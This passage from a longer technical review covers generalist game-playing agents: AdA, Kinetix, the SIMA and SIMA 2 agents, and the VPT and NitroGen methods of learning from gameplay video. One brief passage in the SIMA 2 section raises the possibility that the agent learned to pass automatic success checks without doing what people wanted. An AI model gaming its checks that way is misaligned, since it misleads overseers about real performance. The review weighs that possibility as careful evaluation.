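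This requires a much longer memory than Gato or the Multi-Game Decision Transformer had. AdA uses a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, the agent failed to adapt. Adding an attention mechanism, which let the network look back at stored moments, restored most of the lost performance.

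AdA's automatic curriculum keeps an archive of useful tasks. It scores each task by its estimated regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved, and replaces the lowest-scoring tasks with new high-regret ones. The score uses only the last trial, so the curriculum favours tasks that AdA still has not mastered after practice. Both this method and a simpler filter like the one used for the first XLand agent did much better than choosing tasks at random.

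### Scores over repeated trials

Extra trials raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out generated tasks. The second trial brought an especially large gain, and scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as AdA had in a training episode. Preparing for several trials did not make its first attempt worse.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players' did, particularly over the first few trials. This supports the claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people in XLand. However, the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison can't precisely rank skill. People could solve some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which very rarely comes up in XLand.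 AdA did better on some tasks that demanded complicated control.

AdA also scored higher in later trials when a skilled agent played the first trial in its place, though not as high as the demonstrator. Gato had not benefited significantly from demonstrations in its early tests on new environments.

Bauer and colleagues then varied the size of the system:

| What they increased | Range | Result |
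|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially after several trials |
| Memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially on the hardest tasks |
| Task pool | 200 million to 25 billion tasks | Higher scores, with a larger gain for larger models |

Larger models also need more computation to run, and for a fixed amount of computation the largest was not always the best. When trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter transformer did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller network only when it learned partly from a 23-million-parameter teacher for its first 4 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues suspect that agents pick up bad internal representations early in training, and that a teacher helps them avoid this.

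### Beyond one body and one set of controls

Neither XLand study tests free-form language. The goals are formulas with one exact meaning, so the agent doesn't have to handle different phrasings of the same request or requests that leave something unsaid. Every task also has the same physics and controls, and the reward depends on a simulator that can check each relation exactly, which commercial games rarely provide.

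*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) loosened one of these restrictions. Its generator builds 2D machines and obstacles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, so the agent may control a car in one level and a robot arm in the next. But the goal is always for a green shape to touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent receives the position, speed and other properties of each part rather than an image.

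Kinetix selects levels by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level scores 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.09 if it solves it 90% of the time, and 0 if it always or never solves it. In preliminary experiments, a regret-based curriculum like the one that helped AdA did no better than random levels, so a curriculum that works in one task space may fail in another.

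After 5 billion steps on generated levels, agents could solve most of the small hand-made levels zero-shot and some of the medium ones. Progress on large levels was slow and uneven. Fine-tuning usually beat training from scratch, most strikingly on a level where a car has to back away from its target to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent reached it about 5% of the time without having seen the level, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that only two of their 74 hand-made levels could be solved by fine-tuning but not by training from scratch.

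Kinetix has also been difficult for other kinds of agent. In *DeepPHY* (2025), a test of vision-language models on physical tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a success rate of over 60% on small levels but under 15% on large ones. *Vintix II* (2026) tested an agent that, like AdA, adapts without changing its weights. The agent matched expert performance on many of its training levels, but on only one of six held-out Kinetix levels. On the other five, it scored between 0 and 0.4, where 1 is expert performance.

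Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that more varied training tasks have both a benefit and a drawback, as described in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. Their environment, Banyan, is a grid world in which agents combine objects by following recipes they have to discover. Agents that had trained on more varied maps, objects or recipes lost less of their success rate when they moved to a new set of tasks.

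The agents then kept training through a sequence of ten task sets. A little variety helped them learn each new set, but with a lot of variety, their success on new tasks levelled off while they kept improving on old ones. Seth and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger networks, with other learning algorithms and in Kinetix. AdA's gains from a larger task pool are consistent with this, since AdA's weights were fixed during testing. The plateau is a problem for XLand's goal of an agent that never stops learning. Starting each generation with a new network may be one way around it. In XLand, the fifth generation overtook the fourth even when the fourth had the same amount of extra training. SIMA 2's self-training and Game2Player, which trains agents in machine-made games, later used generated practice too.

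## SIMA: following short written instructions in commercial 3D games

XLand used formulas as goals, so it did not show whether one agent could follow ordinary English in games made for human players. Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent, announced in March 2024, was an attempt to do this. A person types a short request, such as "go to your ship" or "cut the potato", and the agent succeeds by doing what the person asked, rather than by winning or scoring points.

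### The games and the interface

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes partnerships with eight studios, covering nine games, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky, the factory-building game Satisfactory, and Goat Simulator 3. The team also used four research environments, including Construction Lab, where agents build sculptures out of blocks, and Playhouse, where they handle toys and household objects in furnished rooms. All these worlds are in 3D, and the player looks either through the character's eyes or over its shoulder. In the talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* (2024), Marino, one of the project's researchers, adds that the team preferred open worlds that interest people and do not focus on violence.

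Abi Raad and colleagues published scores for seven of these worlds: the games Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim, and the research environments Playhouse, Construction Lab and WorldLab. They had too little data or too few tests for the others.

In every world, the agent receives only the screen image and the instruction, and it acts only through the keyboard and mouse. It has no access to the game's source code or internal state. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes SIMA this way. This restriction makes new games easier to add, but it also means that the exact reward XLand's simulator provided is unavailable. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore used behavior cloning, which required recordings of people playing, with instructions attached.

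### Instructions written before or after the play

Some recordings came from people who played freely on their own, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. The rest came from pairs. A "setter" watched the game and gave instructions, and a "solver" controlled the character and carried them out.

Playing alone produces varied and natural behavior, but the instruction did not cause that behavior. Suppose a player in Valheim is running from an enemy, passes a bush and grabs some raspberries. The label "get raspberries" is accurate, but most of the key presses it covers were for escaping the enemy, and a policy trained on them may learn that getting raspberries involves a lot of running. In a setter-solver recording, the request comes first and causes the actions. If the setter had asked for wood instead, the solver would have turned towards a tree.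 *SIMA 2* describes the same two methods and gives this tighter causal link as the reason for using pairs.

DeepMind had developed the setter-solver method in simpler worlds. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), its Interactive Agents Group put two people in a virtual playroom. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room and typed a specific request. The prompts ensured that the data covered the skills the researchers wanted, and the setters added variety by turning 24 basic prompts into 320,144 different requests over 610,608 episodes.

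Some requests were ambiguous. When one setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a toy aeroplane, the solver lifted a keyboard that was also near the table. A follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), collected almost three years of play in the larger Playhouse. In SIMA's version, the setter and solver share one view of the game, so that their recordings match those of people playing alone.

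Play can also be labelled afterwards without annotators. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) trained a Minecraft agent by picking a later moment in a recording and treating what was on screen then as the goal of the play leading up to it. This produced 54 million frames with goals, about a month of play. The researchers wrote instructions by hand for only 2,000 short clips, which helped a second network translate text into visual goals. Because they started from an existing Minecraft policy, the extra training cost $60 in computing.

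### From screen and sentence to key presses

SIMA combines pretrained networks for vision with new networks for almost everything else.

- **Image encoder.** SPARC, with 400 million parameters, had learned to match details of images to text. It processes the current screen.
- **Video encoder.** Phenaki, with 1.1 billion parameters, had learned to predict video. It processes recent frames, which contain information about movement.
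- **Text encoder.** This network turns the instruction into lists of numbers. The team trained it from scratch on the instructions in the game data.
- **Memory.** One transformer combines the image, video and text features. Another, called a Transformer-XL, also attends to the agent's earlier internal states.
- **Action output.** A policy network uses the result to choose the next eight keyboard and mouse actions.

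The team also fine-tuned both vision encoders on its game recordings, SPARC through behavior cloning and Phenaki through video prediction. During training, SIMA also had to predict whether it had reached its goal. The design builds on DeepMind's Playhouse agents, whose 2021 version already produced eight sets of movements for each new observation.

### Amplifying the instruction

If most players in a forest chop wood, a behavior-cloned policy can predict their actions well without using the instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and fell back on such habits. They corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that SIMA also uses. At each step, the policy calculates its action scores once with the instruction and once without it, and the method then enlarges the difference:

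ℓ_guided = ℓ(o, g) + λ[ℓ(o, g) − ℓ(o)]

ℓ denotes the logits, the network's raw scores for the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. The observation is o, the instruction is g, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. With λ = 0, the policy acts as it would without guidance. One network can produce scores both with and without a goal if its training sometimes leaves out the goal, which Lifshitz and colleagues did 10% of the time.

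Suppose the agent is facing a tree, there is a flower to its right, and the instruction is "pick a flower". With λ = 2, the calculation might look like this:

| Action | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Guided score | Probability before guidance | Probability after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the tree | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 57% | 7% |
| Turn to the flower | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 35% | 90% |
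| Jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 3% |

The instruction raises the score for turning to the flower from 0.5 to 1.5, and guidance adds twice that difference, bringing the score to 3.5. The probability of turning to the flower is then e^3.5 / (e^1 + e^3.5 + e^0) = 33.1/36.8, or about 90%. Without guidance, the instruction would still have moved the scores in the right direction, but the agent would most likely have chopped the tree.

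With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as without it. Performance peaked with λ between 5 and 7 and fell at higher values. Abi Raad and colleagues tested guidance in Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab. SIMA did noticeably worse without it, but still significantly better than an agent trained without language. So SIMA had already learned to respond to instructions, and guidance strengthened that response. Guidance cannot create a response that SIMA hasn't learned, because if an unfamiliar word doesn't change the scores, the difference that λ multiplies is zero.

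### Success on short tasks

Abi Raad and colleagues chose test tasks by combining a list of common English verbs with verbs that had come up in play. Each task pairs a saved game state with an instruction. The 1,485 tasks fall into nine categories, including movement ("jump"), resource gathering ("get raspberries") and object management ("use the analysis visor"). Google DeepMind counts 600 basic skills in the evaluation.

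SIMA did better in Playhouse and WorldLab than in the commercial games. It completed 40% of the tasks in Goat Simulator 3, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a DeepLearning.AI summary. Construction Lab, a research environment, was also difficult, so commercial graphics and menus are not the only obstacle. Success varied widely between skills, even between kinds of movement. Marino suspects that SIMA struggles with tasks that require precise control. On later, stricter tests, SIMA completed 31% of tasks and its successor 65%, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

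To compare SIMA with people, Abi Raad and colleagues used a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky. Expert players completed 60%, SIMA 34% and an agent trained without language 11%. The experts' score shows how strict the test was, and even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because the human judges sometimes disagreed about ambiguous tasks. The 11% shows that an agent can complete some tasks just by doing what players usually do in that situation. Frederic Besse, a research engineer on the project, said in remarks reported by Fast Company Middle East that when the agent fails, its behavior often looks intentional, but it doesn't start the action it needs.

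### Does practice in one game help in another?

Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with specialist agents, each of which was trained on data from only one world but used the same pretrained vision encoders as SIMA. They divided each agent's success rate in a world by the rate of the specialist trained on that world, then averaged the results over the seven worlds.

| Agent | Training data | Average score relative to specialists |
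|---|---|---|
| SIMA | All worlds except two games, Hydroneer and Wobbly Life | 167% |
| Specialist | The test world only | 100% |
| Left-out agent | The same worlds as SIMA, minus the test world | About 90% |
| Agent without language | The same worlds as SIMA, but no instructions | Just over 30% |

SIMA significantly outperformed the specialist in every world, the opposite of Gato's result on Atari. SIMA's worlds have much more in common than Atari games do. A player can usually walk, turn the camera and pick something up in the same way in all of them. IMPALA's results showed the same contrast between DMLab and Atari.

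The 167% figure is relative to the specialists, so it can make SIMA's play look better than it was. If a specialist completed 20% of its tasks, an agent at 167% would complete about 33%. Specialists with little data may also be easy to beat. The team had few recordings of Goat Simulator 3 and expected that game's specialist to overfit, so it saved the specialist at several points in training and used the best version. This favoured the specialist and so makes SIMA's lead more convincing. The agents with parts removed were each trained only once, while SIMA was trained three times, so small differences between them mean little.

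The left-out agent scored about three times as high on average as the agent without language, even though only the agent without language had practised in the world where it was tested. This is good evidence that the skill of following instructions transfers. Abi Raad and colleagues report that left-out agents could handle general navigation, such as "go down the hill", and could sometimes grab an object of a given color. Color names are the same across games, and the left mouse button grabs or uses things in most of the games.

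Results varied by world, though. Agents matched or beat the specialist in some worlds left out of their training and fell well short in others. The average also includes three research environments, and a score of 90% means only that an agent did nearly as well as a specialist that was itself far from reliable. SIMA completed little beyond the most basic tasks when Google DeepMind later tested it in ASKA and Minecraft, two survival games absent from its training. The 2024 result is therefore evidence that skills shared across games transfer, but not that an agent can learn a new game's particular rules.

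Abi Raad and colleagues also tested the pretrained vision encoders, SPARC and Phenaki, by replacing them with an image network that started from random weights. Performance dropped significantly overall. According to Marino, pretraining helped in every world, though to varying degrees. General knowledge of images and video evidently helped SIMA make better use of its game data.

### Ten seconds and the annotators' words

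The team trained SIMA mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Abi Raad and colleagues say they kept tasks short because the problem is hard. The agent has to handle detailed images, many possible key and mouse combinations, and a range of requests that grows with the time allowed. Short instructions such as "go to the tree" are also easier to reuse across games, while a full recipe for building a camp may work in only one.

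Longer tasks are also harder for an agent trained by imitation. As *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains, any departure from the recorded behavior can take the agent into situations missing from its training data. After a wrong turn, the agent has little time to make further mistakes in a ten-second task, but it might have to recover from many in a ten-minute one.

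A person or another model can do the planning and give the agent one step at a time. Lifshitz and colleagues tested this with STEVE-1, using video clips as goals. When they asked directly for a tower or wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. It built the tower 50% of the time when they first had it collect dirt, and made planks 70% of the time when they first asked for logs. SIMA itself had no way to turn "find resources and build a camp" into a plan, but Abi Raad and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply the steps.

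SIMA's text encoder learned only from the instructions in the game data, so it learned no meaning for words the annotators never used. SPARC was trained on images paired with text from far beyond these games, but SIMA used only SPARC's image encoder. SIMA might therefore have had useful visual features for a tractor but been unable to interpret "drive the tractor" if "tractor" never appeared in the annotations.

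Even with pretraining on text, an agent can be sensitive to how an instruction is worded. STEVE-1 used a text encoder trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, but it collected about 9 blocks of dirt when told "get dirt" and about 27 when given a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways. SIMA could not produce text, so it could not ask what an unclear instruction meant.

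## SIMA 2: the agent rebuilt on a large language model

The first SIMA agent had trouble with words missing from its game data, and it could not reply to the person giving it instructions. In November 2025, Google DeepMind rebuilt the agent around a single pretrained model. The new agent, described in *SIMA 2*, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite trained further on gameplay. Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent That Learns* gives the version as 2.5. The team chose Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models, over the more capable Gemini Pro because an agent in a running game has to respond quickly.

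Gemini is a vision-language model, which means it was pretrained on images and text and outputs text. Training it further to output control actions turns it into a vision-language-action model, a design robotics researchers were already using. Gemini already knows what a tractor looks like and what color a ripe tomato is, so it mainly has to learn from the game data how to move around and use the controls. However, training on key presses could damage what the model learned before.

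### One step of play

SIMA 2 receives the instruction, recent images of the game and a record of its own earlier output. Like its predecessor, it has no access to the game's internal state. It writes text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys. The text can also contain internal reasoning and replies to the user. At each step, the model chooses which of these to produce, so it can, for example, keep walking without commenting.

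In one example from *SIMA 2*, the agent stands in a street and the user describes a house by comparing it to a tomato.

| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction (input) | "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" |
| Images (input) | Recent frames showing the street and its houses |
| Internal reasoning (output) | The description fits the red house down the street on the right |
| Reply (output) | A short message to the user |
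| Actions (output) | Key presses and mouse movements that take the character to the red house |

The model's reasoning becomes part of its input for the actions that follow. Before choosing where to walk, it turns "ripe tomato" into "the red house on the right", which is much closer to the instructions in its game data.

Other demonstrations also rely on Gemini's earlier training. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although its game data contained only English ones. When given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, it chopped down a tree. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked over to one, read the text that appeared on screen and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. The team selected these demonstrations and gives no success rates for them, so the examples don't show how reliably SIMA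 2 handles such requests.

### Learning from play, explanations and tests

SIMA 2 was trained on seven commercial games, including Valheim, Satisfactory and the newly added Space Engineers, and three research environments. Most of these were also used to train the first SIMA. Recordings of people playing make up most of the training data.

The team cut most recordings into "spans", short clips that each have a single instruction. An hour of Valheim might become one clip of the player gathering wood, another of building a fire and a third of cooking meat. The training is still behavior cloning, in which the model learns to write the text commands that correspond to the player's actions in each clip.

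These recordings show what players did but rarely what they were thinking, and they rarely include conversation with an assistant. A model trained on them alone would have no examples of reasoning, talking and acting together. The team therefore made "bridge" data by using Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of high-quality clips. The added text fitted what the player could see and did next. Some examples show the player correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row or remembering something from earlier. Others show the character standing still after finishing a task, so that the agent learns to stop.

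Gemini Pro's explanations, like the labels that players add to their own recordings, may fit the behavior without giving its actual cause. For example, Gemini Pro may write that a player turned left to look for wood when the player did it out of habit. Training on such text can still help, because it gives the agent sensible reasons to act on, but it does not guarantee that the agent's stated reasons drive its actions.

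During this stage, the team also mixed in data of the kind used for Gemini's pretraining. They found the mixture crucial for preserving the model's vision, dialogue and reasoning, though they do not report results for a version trained without it.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. Each task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a test for success. Contractors started from random points in the games, looked around and suggested things to do nearby. The team then ran the success tests on all its human recordings to find more tasks. If a test detected that a player had picked up a stone, for example, the team could pair that goal with a nearby saved state. They removed tasks that people could not complete within the time limit.

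The agent earned a reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about what was on screen. On some tasks, it earned additional rewards for following instructions closely. This reinforcement learning took place only in the training games, so ASKA and Minecraft remained held out.

### Twice the success rate, on a harder test

SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA in the training games and came close to human performance. The team used new tests that were much stricter than those from 2024, so the first SIMA scored lower on them than it did in its own paper.

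Many tests check for on-screen text, such as the name of a menu. Previously, an agent could pass by briefly opening the right menu while pressing keys roughly at random. Now, where it makes sense, the text has to stay on screen for several seconds. Some tests also fail an agent that keeps acting for too long after finishing.

The team also added many sequences of tasks, in which the agent gets each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete only about half of all three-step sequences, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

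SIMA 2 had an advantage on these tests because its bridge data included examples of stopping. Part of its lead may therefore come from stopping at the right time rather than from playing better, although stopping is useful in an agent that has to wait for its next instruction. Its reinforcement learning also used automatic success tests, so it might have learned to pass them without doing what a person would want. SIMA 2's success rate also roughly doubled on tasks judged by human raters, which makes this explanation of the gain less likely.

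"Near human" here means close to the performance of people who had experience with each game and faced the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. These players sometimes failed because they were not paying attention at the start or because the connection lagged. The team also tested people without time limits and treated those scores as an approximate upper bound.

SIMA 2 came closest to human performance in interaction, such as using a workbench, and in object management, such as picking up or dropping things. It was weaker in resource gathering and combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and attacking quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it and make split-second decisions. People did much better at combat without the test's time limit, so the limit accounts for part of the difficulty.

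### Minecraft and ASKA

*SIMA 2* also reports success rates for two held-out games, which are unfamiliar in different ways.

ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and gives its inhabitants jobs. It looks different from the training games and has its own menus and rules, but like Valheim it involves gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting. The team chose ASKA partly because it only became available in June 2024, so Gemini is less likely to have learned much about it from the internet.

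Minecraft is almost the reverse case, since there are many guides, videos and discussions about it online, and Gemini learned what the game looks like and the terms used in it during pretraining. But SIMA 2 had never trained on recordings of Minecraft play paired with key presses, and had received no rewards in the game. The test therefore measures whether the agent can use what Gemini has learned about Minecraft to act in it, rather than whether it can work out an unknown game.

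The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from MineDojo, a collection of written tasks with automatic checks. The 50 tasks cover combat, gathering resources and making tools, and each has 15 starting conditions. SIMA 2 succeeded in 26 of them, including collecting coal and fighting zombies. The first SIMA succeeded in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

If one success was enough to count a category, SIMA 2's success in 26 categories could mean an overall success rate anywhere from 3.5% (26 of 750 attempts) to 52% (390 of 750). Its overall rate was more than 10 percentage points above the first SIMA's, which rules out the bottom of that range.

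The lead in ASKA was also more than 10 points. The first SIMA could generally do only the simplest things there, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. It failed when asked to find a campfire, although campfires had appeared in its training games. SIMA 2 looked around, saw a possible campfire in the distance, walked over to check and reported that it had found one. It also used unfamiliar menus by reading the text on the buttons.

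To show how hard these tasks are, the team tested video game players who were new to the game in question and gave them written instructions on its controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, the players completed about 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and about 32% of a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game.

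The SIMA 2 paper also warns against reading too much into a direct comparison between people and the agent. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored poorly. People also learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts. This makes the comparison a fairer test of zero-shot play but leaves out one of the main human advantages. Someone who has found the crafting menu once will open it much faster next time, while SIMA 2 needs either further training or a record of the discovery in its short memory.

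The team also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, an action-adventure game with a fixed story and a darker look than the training games. The player cleans a planet with a handheld suction device, which none of the training games had. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. This is an encouraging sign that it can learn an unfamiliar control from on-screen hints, but the person supplied the goals, and the team did not measure a success rate. The team also tried the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3 and let it practise in ASKA on tasks set by Gemini. Both experiments belong with the later work on machine-made practice.

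### Gemini before the game training

Much of SIMA 2's knowledge comes from Gemini, but Gemini completed few tasks in the games without further training. On the automatically scored tasks in the 10 training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% and Gemini Pro 7.0%, even though the team worked considerably on prompts to help them write actions in the correct format.

Pro, the more capable model, did better than Flash-Lite, but the gap was tiny compared with the effect of game training on Flash-Lite. Evidently, a model that can recognize a campfire and describe how to reach it can't necessarily steer a character there with a keyboard and mouse. The team concludes that current pretraining on text and images does not produce this skill by itself.

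That conclusion applies to the Gemini models of 2025, and newer models have had much more practice with computer controls. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) entered Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash in four competitions at a computer vision conference. The models used a keyboard and mouse to do tasks in physical or 3D settings, such as exploring a scene and selecting regions of it. But the researchers built special software for each competition, and each operation finished before the next began. These conditions are much easier than a game in which a deer runs away while the model is choosing its next key press, so the experiment does not show how newer models would do on SIMA 2's tests.

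### What the game training cost

Training a network on new material can erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greater here because recordings of key presses look very different from the text and images in Gemini's original training. The SIMA 2 team therefore compared the agent with the original Flash-Lite on three tests unrelated to games.

| Test | Change after imitation training | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
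|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

All these changes are relative to the original model's score. For example, if Flash-Lite had answered 60 out of 100 science questions correctly, a loss of 19.5% would mean that SIMA 2 answered about 48 correctly.

*SIMA 2* calls these losses "only a minor regression", which understates the drops in mathematics and science. It adds that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. That is roughly right on average across the three tests, but the mathematics score partly recovered, the science score fell a little further and the loss in programming doubled. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

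Still, SIMA 2 kept most of its ability on all three tests, and some similar models have done far worse. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, only on recordings of robot actions. The model's score on POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-and-answer data did not prevent the damage.

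SIMA 2's better result could come from its different base model, its data mixture, or the choice to write actions as text, which keeps the new task closer to the old one. The two projects used different tests and training data, so comparing them cannot show which of these mattered. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes mixing in ordinary data as the most common effective remedy, but says this does not remove the mismatch between the two kinds of data. Researchers also have to find a good ratio between them, and testing each ratio means training a model that may have billions of parameters.

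Another option is to leave the vision-language model unchanged and train only a small action module attached to it. That protects the model's earlier abilities but limits how well it can adapt to control. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (November 2026) tries to restore abilities lost during action training by merging the parameters of the original model and the action-trained one, without further training. The problem was evidently still open a year after SIMA 2.

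### Gemini Pro gives the instructions

SIMA 2 runs on a small model for speed, so the team also tried pairing it with a larger one, Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro periodically receives video of recent play and writes the next instruction, which SIMA 2 carries out with the keyboard and mouse. Gemini Pro also writes a summary of what has happened and receives it the next time it runs. The summary acts as a longer memory because it can preserve facts after the original images are gone.

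In one demonstration, Gemini Pro and the agent received a diagram showing how to build a campfire. Gemini Pro had to interpret the diagram, divide the job into steps and track which were done. The agent collected wood and stone, found the campfire in the build menu and placed it.

In another demonstration, the user first told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. It then went left when told to "go right" and stayed on the ground when told to "jump". This requires remembering the first instruction, whereas SIMA 2 alone usually follows the most recent one. The pair also played a guessing game in which the agent explored the world and asked yes-or-no questions to find out which object the user had in mind.

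Each model makes up for a weakness in the other. Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the game tasks when it had to operate the controls itself, but here it can leave them to SIMA 2. But a better planner will not help much when a single step is too difficult for SIMA 2. If SIMA 2 cannot catch the deer, dividing the hunt into "approach the deer" and "attack the deer" does not solve the problem. The team presents these cases as examples and does not report how often the pair succeeds compared with SIMA 2 alone.

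### What remained difficult

Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode" and that previous attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. That is a little harsh on the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and the first SIMA, but neither could do much in an unfamiliar game without further training, and SIMA 2 made its clearest progress there. Togelius was open-minded about using the agent in robotics but cautioned that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

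The team lists several remaining problems. SIMA 2 struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether each goal has been met. Its memory is short because processing a longer history would slow its responses. It also still has difficulty with precise keyboard and mouse control and with understanding complicated 3D scenes. Google DeepMind released the agent as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and game developers, according to the *SIMA 2* announcement.

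SIMA 2 was still the latest version on Google DeepMind's website in early November 2026, and the company had not announced a successor by early December. The next stage of the research may take place in EVE Online, a space game launched in 2003 in which thousands of players share one universe. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with the game's developer, Fenris Creations, to study memory, continual learning and planning over weeks or months. The work will start in an offline copy of the game, away from human players.

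## NitroGen: learning controls from gameplay video, without instructions

SIMA 2 learned to act from recordings of ten games and research environments. Each recording had to include the player's key presses, so adding a game meant having people play it with logging software running. Online video covers far more games, but it contains only pictures and sound. Behavior cloning also needs the action that goes with each frame, and a video of someone chopping down a tree does not record when they pressed the mouse button.

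### Inferring actions from what happened next

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) recovered the missing actions for one game, Minecraft. The OpenAI team recorded contractors' screens, keys and mouse movements, and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. The team ran this model on a much larger collection of online videos, then trained a policy on the inferred actions by behavior cloning.

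The inverse dynamics model has an easier job than the policy because it also receives later frames:

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at time t and o_T is the last frame of the clip. Suppose a player comes to a fork in a path. If the view swings left in the next few frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. The policy has to predict that movement before it happens, and the movement depends on where the player wants to go. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a behavior-cloned policy.

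Their best inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of contractor play. On recordings it had not trained on, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. For mouse movements, its R² was 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video and kept 70,000 after filtering out other game modes and footage overlaid with logos or the player's face. This gave them about 36 hours of unlabeled video for each labeled hour. Even 100 labeled hours might have been enough, because in a smaller experiment, training the inverse dynamics model on more than that hardly increased the number of items the resulting policies crafted.

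Without further training, the policy chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and occasionally built a crafting table, the workbench that most Minecraft tools require. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The policy was more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on videos of the early game and then training with rewards, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Making one usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. An agent that began with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably.

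Baker and colleagues noted that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". STEVE-1 later addressed this by adding goals to the policy. The inverse dynamics model was also limited to Minecraft, and other games may map keys to on-screen movements differently.

### Reading the controller on the screen

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) avoided much of this guesswork by using videos that already show the player's inputs. Some players run software that draws a small gamepad in a corner of the picture and highlights each button as they press it. The practice began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and spread to other players. The researchers, from NVIDIA and several universities, collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 creators.

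They extracted the actions in three steps.

1. **Find the gamepad.** A program takes 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of controllers. If enough distinctive points match, it cuts out that part of the screen.
2. **Read the inputs.** A second network receives two consecutive pictures of the gamepad. It decides which buttons are down and locates each stick on an 11×11 grid.
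3. **Discard idle play.** The team kept only stretches in which the player was doing something in at least half the time steps. Training on all the video had produced a policy that too often did nothing.

The third step kept 55% of the material, or about 40,000 hours. The team also covered the gamepad shown in every video before training the policy. Otherwise, the policy could have learned to copy the highlighted buttons, which would not be on screen when it played, instead of responding to the game.

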